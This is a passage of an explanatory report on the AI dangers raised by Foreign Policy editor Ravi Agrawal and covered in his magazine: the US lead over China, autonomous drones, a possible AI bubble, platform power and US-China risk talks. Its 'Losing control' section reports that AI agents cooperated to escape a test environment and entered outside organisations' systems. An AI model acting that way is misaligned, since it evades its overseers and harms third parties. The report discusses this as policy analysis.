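Sheehan also told Agrawal that American models are only months ahead of their Chinese competitors. Two estimates from the summer of 2026 support him.

Two estimates of the American lead came around the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. On a CFR podcast, Chris McGuire cited a joint assessment by the American and British governments that put the model about six months behind American ones in cyber capabilities, although Moonshot claimed it was comparable to the best American models. On Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of the AI company Anthropic put the lead at six to nine months.

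The government assessment covers only cyber capabilities, so the gap may be different for other kinds of work. It also covers only one model, Kimi K3, but McGuire thought this was probably the most capable Chinese model, so it is a fair stand-in for China as a whole. Chhabra's figure is higher, and his employer sells frontier models and benefits if customers and governments believe its lead is large. But the lower end of his range matches the government assessment.

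Neither estimate clearly covers models that companies have built but not released. The real lead could be longer if American companies are holding back more than Chinese ones.

Bessent's "trailing substantially" and Sheehan's "only months" can describe the same gap. AI is improving so quickly that six months can separate a model that finds serious software flaws from one that doesn't, and Chhabra argued that the lead matters for this kind of ability. But it will often make little difference to a hospital or a factory if the model it uses is six months behind the best.

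A lead of months is also surprisingly small for a country with about seven times as much compute. It suggests that export controls have slowed China's best laboratories without stopping them. Scharre's comparison with nuclear weapons might have raised hopes of a stronger effect. Benchmark scores don't measure how many people each country's companies can serve, and the American advantage may be clearer there, since every answer a model gives uses compute.

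## Which dangers of AI has he raised, and what has his magazine published on them?

Agrawal has discussed three dangers at some length: new drones in war, a crash in AI investment, and the power of technology companies over what people see and believe. He has expressed only the worry about drones as his own, and it may have little to do with AI. He explored the other two in interviews with guests. His magazine has also covered the risk that people lose control of AI systems, but he doesn't appear to have given his own view on that, or on how governments should regulate AI.

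### What worried him in Kyiv

Agrawal published an essay called "Why My Kyiv Visit Worried Me So Much" in September 2026, then took audience questions on FP Live on 16 September. According to Foreign Policy's summary of the episode, he explained why new drone technology had him worried about conflicts around the world.

Drone technology was changing in two ways that summer, one of which was speed. Hourani (2026) reported in *Reporter's Notebook* that Russian attacks on Kyiv and other cities had intensified since August because Russia had jet-powered versions of its Shahed attack drone that are harder to intercept. Attacks that used to come at night now disrupted the working day. The added speed came from a better engine and did not require AI.

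The other change was autonomy. Most small attack drones need a pilot to steer them by radio, so the enemy can jam the signal, and an army can fly only as many drones as it has pilots. Software that steers the drone removes both limits. Kyrylo Budanov, head of the Ukrainian president's office, said earlier in 2026 that both sides had taken current methods of control as far as they could and that AI would come next, Euromaidan Press reported. In June, Ukraine reportedly used autonomous Hornet drones against supply routes to Crimea. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) describes them as striking "without human intervention".

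That phrase can mean that a person chooses the target and the drone finds its own way there, or that the software also chooses the target. The Hornets seem closer to the first kind, since someone had programmed them to lock on to particular targets. McAuliffe (2026) worries about the second kind in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fearing that the pressure of battle will push humans out of targeting completely.

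Agrawal may share this fear, but he most likely worries about cheap, effective weapons spreading from one war to the next, with AI as one possible part of the problem. He almost certainly heard about autonomous drones while visiting Kyiv that summer, but Foreign Policy's summary mentions neither AI nor autonomy. His worry about other conflicts makes sense without them, because the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds in large numbers, lets an army hit a distant city for roughly the price of a car. A month later, he devoted his closing commentary to how conflicts from Ukraine to Iran are increasingly linked.

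His magazine has published more sceptical views of drones. Foreign Policy's *Ukraine's Success Still Needs Troops More Than Robots* (2026) criticised outsiders for concentrating on Ukraine's technology. An earlier article, in the magazine's *List of AI articles* from 2023 and 2024, argued similarly that drones cannot replace a capable army. Neither argument gives much reason to stop worrying about Kyiv, because drones can still kill people in their homes every week even if they can't win the war.

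### Is AI investment a bubble?

On 30 October 2025 Agrawal interviewed the economist Jared Bernstein, who had chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers. Bernstein and another economist, Ryan Cummings, had just argued in a New York Times article that AI looked like a bubble.

He had explained his reasoning on NPR two weeks earlier, in WRUR's *Is the AI boom an AI bubble?* Buying a share is a bet on a company's future earnings. A bubble forms when investors keep putting in money for a long time without much regard for how much they could plausibly get back or when. Heavy spending on AI therefore doesn't prove that the boom is sound, since investors also spent heavily in every past bubble.

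Bernstein's argument is about the price of AI companies, and he thinks the technology itself could transform the economy. His example is the 19th-century railways. Investors put too much money into them and the crash did great damage, but the railways then made the countries that built them richer.

The harm to everyone else would come mainly through what economists call the wealth effect. People who own shares feel poorer when prices fall, so they spend less, and consumer spending had been driving the American recovery. If households spend three cents less for each dollar they lose, a $10 trillion fall in share prices would cut spending by $300 billion, or about 1 percent of the US economy. Bernstein said a crash could certainly cause a recession. He recalled that unemployment rose by a couple of percentage points after the internet bubble and by more than five after the housing bubble.

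He thought governments could do little to deflate a bubble safely, but could soften a recession with measures such as unemployment insurance. He also thought investors would behave more sensibly if companies were open about valuations and expected returns.

Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, is less worried. In a briefing on AI and the economy, he saw little sign so far that the boom's financing was fragile enough to matter to the whole economy. He and Bernstein could both be right, because falling share prices can cause a wealth effect even without bad loans. The housing crash was so damaging because it shut down credit markets around the world, and Bivens was looking for that kind of fragility. If he is right about the financing, an AI crash would probably look more like the end of the internet bubble than like 2008.

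In early 2026 the hosts of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India’s AI Summit* saw a bubble in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but not in AI generally. They asked whether American investors could keep paying for so much construction until the revenue arrived.

Cummings later defended the bubble argument in a debate with Magnus Grimeland, a venture capitalist. According to Open to Debate's *Will the AI Bubble Burst?*, the other side argues that businesses across the economy already use AI, and that chip and cloud companies are building infrastructure that will last. The first argument is good, because wide use means there are paying customers. The second is weaker, because railways also lasted, yet people who overpaid for them still lost money, and AI chips become obsolete far sooner than rails.

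By early December 2026, more than a year after Agrawal's interview, the crash had not come and investors were still putting enormous sums into AI. This is some evidence against predictions of a quick collapse, but Bernstein had not given a date, and a boom can continue for years before investors lose patience.

Agrawal's own opinion on whether AI is a bubble is unclear. When he devoted an episode to the question, the worry was already widespread: more than half of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey thought AI stocks were in a bubble.

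### Ressa and the power of platforms

Agrawal interviewed Maria Ressa at Foreign Policy's Tech and AI Forum in September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. Ressa co-founded Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The episode came out on September 25, and Foreign Policy said it was about how ordinary people can take back their attention, time and democracies from large technology companies.

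Ressa had already made this argument at an earlier UN gathering, which MediaPost covered. People first lose the battle for facts, she said, because AI systems and social media feeds spread falsehoods faster than anyone can check them. They then lose control over their own behaviour, because platforms hold their attention by making them angry and afraid. She said the last battle is over whether humanity will be in charge, or the machines and the corporations that run them.

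In March 2026, Ressa argued in YPO's *Maria Ressa* (2026) that when technology develops faster than governments can put safeguards in place, voters with a distorted picture of the world elect illiberal leaders. She considered 2026 pivotal to whether news organisations and democratic checks could still function.

She puts most of the blame on feeds. Generative AI makes fake videos easy to produce, but the platform's algorithm determines whether ten people see one or ten million. Labels on fake videos would therefore solve only a small part of the problem she describes. Her argument is weakest in the step from angry users to illiberal governments, since populists were winning elections long before social media existed. "The Myth of Social Media and Populism", published in Foreign Policy, attacks that step and calls the moral panic misplaced. The magazine has also published a warning about AI-made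 misinformation in the 2024 elections.

Agrawal has worried about false information since he reported on WhatsApp rumours in India, and Foreign Policy's introduction to the episode praises Ressa warmly. Ressa thinks technology companies are the main threat to democracy, but there is no clear evidence that Agrawal would go that far. A month before the interview, he told Columbia Journalism Review that trusting sources was "harder than it has ever been". He blamed governments, saying that they push their own versions of events and that many now ignore the rules, and he advised young reporters to be extremely sceptical of the official line. His complaint about technology companies was that their algorithms are a poor foundation for a magazine's business.

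### What the magazine has printed

Foreign Policy's first big effort on AI under Agrawal was its Summer 2023 issue, which came out about half a year after ChatGPT. Foreign Policy (2023) recommended four articles from the issue to listeners of the Scharre interview. Scharre wrote about chips in "AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming". Stanley McChrystal, the retired general who had commanded American forces in Afghanistan, wrote "AI Has Entered the Situation Room". Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, wrote "How to Regulate AI", and Sasha Polakow-Suransky, an editor at the magazine, wrote "Can ChatGPT Explain Geopolitics?"

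The issue treated AI mainly as something for governments to use, limit or fight over. The positions in later articles differ more sharply. The table sorts a sample of these articles by the position in the title or summary. The sample includes one by Fareed Zakaria, Agrawal's former boss at CNN, one by Sarosh Nagar and David Eaves about reporting AI failures, and one by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

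| Position | 2023–24 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can or should do more about AI | "How Washington Missed the Boat on AI Regulation" | Zakaria, "America Can Regulate AI—and Still Win the AI Race"; Nagar and Eaves, "The World Needs to Know When AI Goes Wrong" |
| Rules are hard to write or could backfire | "Why It's So Hard to Regulate AI"; "What if Regulation Makes the AI Monopoly Worse?" | |
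| Washington and Beijing should talk about AI risks | | Xiao; Singer |
| Washington and Beijing won't cooperate | | Palmer |
| People worry about the wrong thing | "The Myth of Social Media and Populism"; "Can Chatbots Help You Build a Bioweapon?" | "Ukraine's Success Still Needs Troops More Than Robots" |

The earlier argument about regulation was mostly domestic. One writer complained that Congress's road map failed to address the main problems. Another feared that regulation would help the biggest companies in an already concentrated industry. This can happen when rules are expensive to follow, because start-ups often can't afford the compliance departments that large companies can.

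By 2026 the argument was mostly about China. The case against regulation that Zakaria's title disputes had become the standard one in Washington. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) described it as the main argument of Trump and many Republicans, and quoted Trump's fear of ending up "in a very bad position" if America doesn't win. The table may exaggerate how much the magazine changed, though, because it lists only six articles from 2025 and 2026.

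These choices show what Agrawal thinks is worth arguing about, but not which side he is on. He published both Singer's case for cooperation with China and Palmer's case that it wouldn't happen, and he can't agree with both. A position the magazine never published would be more revealing. For example, none of the titles or summaries in the sample calls for a halt to AI development, even though people outside the magazine have argued for one for years. If a complete list had no such article either, it would suggest that he or his staff found the idea too impractical, or that nobody had sent them a good case for it.

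### Whether to talk to China about AI risks

Singer wrote just before American and Chinese delegations were due to meet in September 2026 to discuss AI risks. He rejected the call for a full treaty because the two countries can't yet agree on which risks are most serious. He also rejected the view that talks are pointless until China is desperate. An AI model that helps terrorists make a pathogen or attack financial markets is dangerous to both countries, whichever built it.

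His proposal starts from the fact that neither the United States nor China can reliably tell whether an AI model is safe, and neither has safeguards that would stop the most extreme misuse. China's safety testing is improving but is less mature than that of the United States. Technical exchanges could help, but each government is afraid of sharing information that would improve the other's models.

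Singer proposes that officials discuss general approaches without revealing the details. They could discuss how to test more models for more kinds of danger, or how to monitor a model so that it can't leave its test environment, but not the methods they use to provoke unsafe behaviour. American experts could explain how they decided who should have access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, without revealing how it works. The countries would also plan for crises and invest in ways to check each other's promises, with small agreements building the trust needed for larger ones.

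Palmer argues against this that Trump and Xi have fundamentally different ideas about what AI is. Two governments that fear the same accident can cooperate even if they distrust each other, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons. But if one leader mainly sees a race to win, and the other mainly sees a tool for industry and political control, they may not fear the same accident. Trump's remark about winning fits this account.

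Singer's plan is also difficult in practice because the general approaches that are safe to share are often public already, and he would keep secret the details that would help most. Even so, his proposal is the better guide to what officials should try, because it takes few resources and doesn't require the two leaders to agree. Palmer may still be right that little will come of it while those leaders are in office.

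### Losing control

Singer's article also contains the clearest statement about loss of control in the sample. He cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, worked together to break out of a test environment and got into the internal systems of outside organisations. Singer concludes that AI "already operates beyond human control". The incident shows that agents can escape a test and harm third parties, but not how often this happens or whether people could stop a more capable system that did the same.

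The incident is also a good argument for the kind of reporting in Nagar and Eaves's title. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published a report on it, and Singer wants American and Chinese experts to study it together. They couldn't if OpenAI had kept the failure to itself, as a company worried about its reputation might prefer.

"Losing control" can also mean that citizens have little say over a technology that affects their lives. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who studies AI policy, described this loss when he told Phillips that AI is taking power and agency away from people. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

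Ressa's work covers both senses. She co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and one of the panel's briefs is about AI agents, the risk of losing human control, and misalignment, which is when a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Foreign Policy linked to the brief under Agrawal's interview with her. The link shows that someone at the magazine thought the brief relevant, but not that Agrawal asked about it. The published description of the interview is about attention, time and democracy, which belong to Giansiracusa's sense of the phrase.

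The nearest Agrawal has come to a position of his own on regulation also dates from before the AI boom. In 2018, he called for written rules on internet shutdowns in India and for a media literacy campaign. He might favour something similar for AI, but he doesn't seem to have said so.
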